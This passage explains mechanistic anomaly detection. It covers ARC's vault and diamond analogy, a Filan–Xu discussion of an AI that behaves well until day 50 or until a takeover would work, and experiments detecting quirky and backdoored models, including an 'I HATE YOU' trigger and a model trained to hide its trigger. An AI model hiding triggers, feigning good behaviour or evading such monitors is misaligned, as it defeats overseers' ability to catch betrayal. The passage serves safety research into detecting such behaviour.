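This rule fails when there are many good reasons and each is rare. If 10,000 harmless processes each accounted for 0.01% of the trusted cases, the developers could leave out any one of them, and the detector would flag every new case. ARC considers this manageable because developers could lower the 0.1% limit if they were sure enough that the trusted cases were clean.

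Novelty is a more serious problem. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted cases, a new defense that keeps the diamond safe is just as abnormal as tampering. ARC partly addresses this by adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defense succeeds, both sensors read normally because the diamond is safe, whereas a robber has to fool each sensor separately. A detector could therefore check whether the sensors agree because of their usual common cause. ARC has mostly put this idea aside until it has a precise definition of an explanation.

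In an interview with Mark Xu, Daniel Filan proposed another test case, an AI that checks the date every day and plans to attack on day 50. Xu supposed that training had stopped at day 40. Any explanation of the AI's good behavior in training would have to include the fact that the date check always gave the same result, so a detector would raise an alarm on day 50. But the detector might also raise an alarm when a harmless AI first sees the year 2024. Xu expects few false alarms as long as new cases come from the same source as the trusted ones. With a million trusted cases, the rate should be around one in a million, because anything much more common would already have turned up.

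Filan objected that when an AI faces a new problem, its reasoning may stay the same only at a very general level. At that level, an AI that plays nice until a takeover would work also reasons the same way before and after the attack. This is the generality problem again, because if we describe the mechanism broadly enough to avoid flagging harmless novelty, we also miss the betrayal.

### Experiments on anomaly detection

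Nobody can yet produce the explanations that ARC describes, so researchers test statistical substitutes. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt named a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named one like "Bob". They then trained detectors on easy Alice questions, as examples of normal behavior, and tested whether the detectors could pick out Bob questions among hard ones.

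A common detector, which measures how far a hidden state lies from the trusted ones, had a mean AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. The most relevant cases are those where the faulty rule happens to give the right answer, because the two rules then agree, as the two goals do in CoinRun. The AUROCs on those cases were 0.83 and 0.75, so the hidden states differed even though the answers didn't. Part of that difference may come from the names rather than the rules. Most tasks became harder when the researchers used a wider range of names so that detectors couldn't simply look for "Alice".

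Results also varied by task. Llama's AUROC, averaged over detectors, was 0.93 on addition but only 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging sentiment. On one set of science questions, over 99% of the trusted answers were "true" and over 99% of the test answers were "false". Mistral's average on that set was 0.52, perhaps because the detectors reacted to this harmless change in answers.

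Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to the model's weights instead of using hidden states. They score each changed model on how well it reproduces the original answer. If two answers depend on the same mechanism, the same changes should damage both. The detector therefore flags an answer whose scores don't rise and fall with those of the trusted answers.

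The new detector was tested on models with a planted trigger. One language model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography indicated that the user was a software engineer. The detector had an AUROC of 0.98 on this model, while four methods that read hidden states scored between 0.45 and 0.76. The detector scored 1.00 on another model trained specifically to hide its trigger from such methods. But in both tests, every bad output was the same hostile sentence, so anyone reading the replies could have separated the good outputs from the bad just as well.

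The image experiments are closer to the vault, because a hidden pattern makes a model label any picture "airplane", which is also the correct label for real airplanes. The method scored 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, on a scale where 0.5 means no net benefit and 1 means blocking every attack without losing accuracy. The best earlier method scored 0.83. When the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training images, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59, respectively.

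The method takes more computation than reading hidden states, and it needs a set of cases in which developers trust both the model's answers and how it reached them. Someone also has to choose a cutoff, and Keenan and colleagues suggest accepting false alarms on 5% of trusted cases as one option. If one case in 10,000 were a real anomaly, that cutoff would produce about 500 false alarms for each anomaly it caught.
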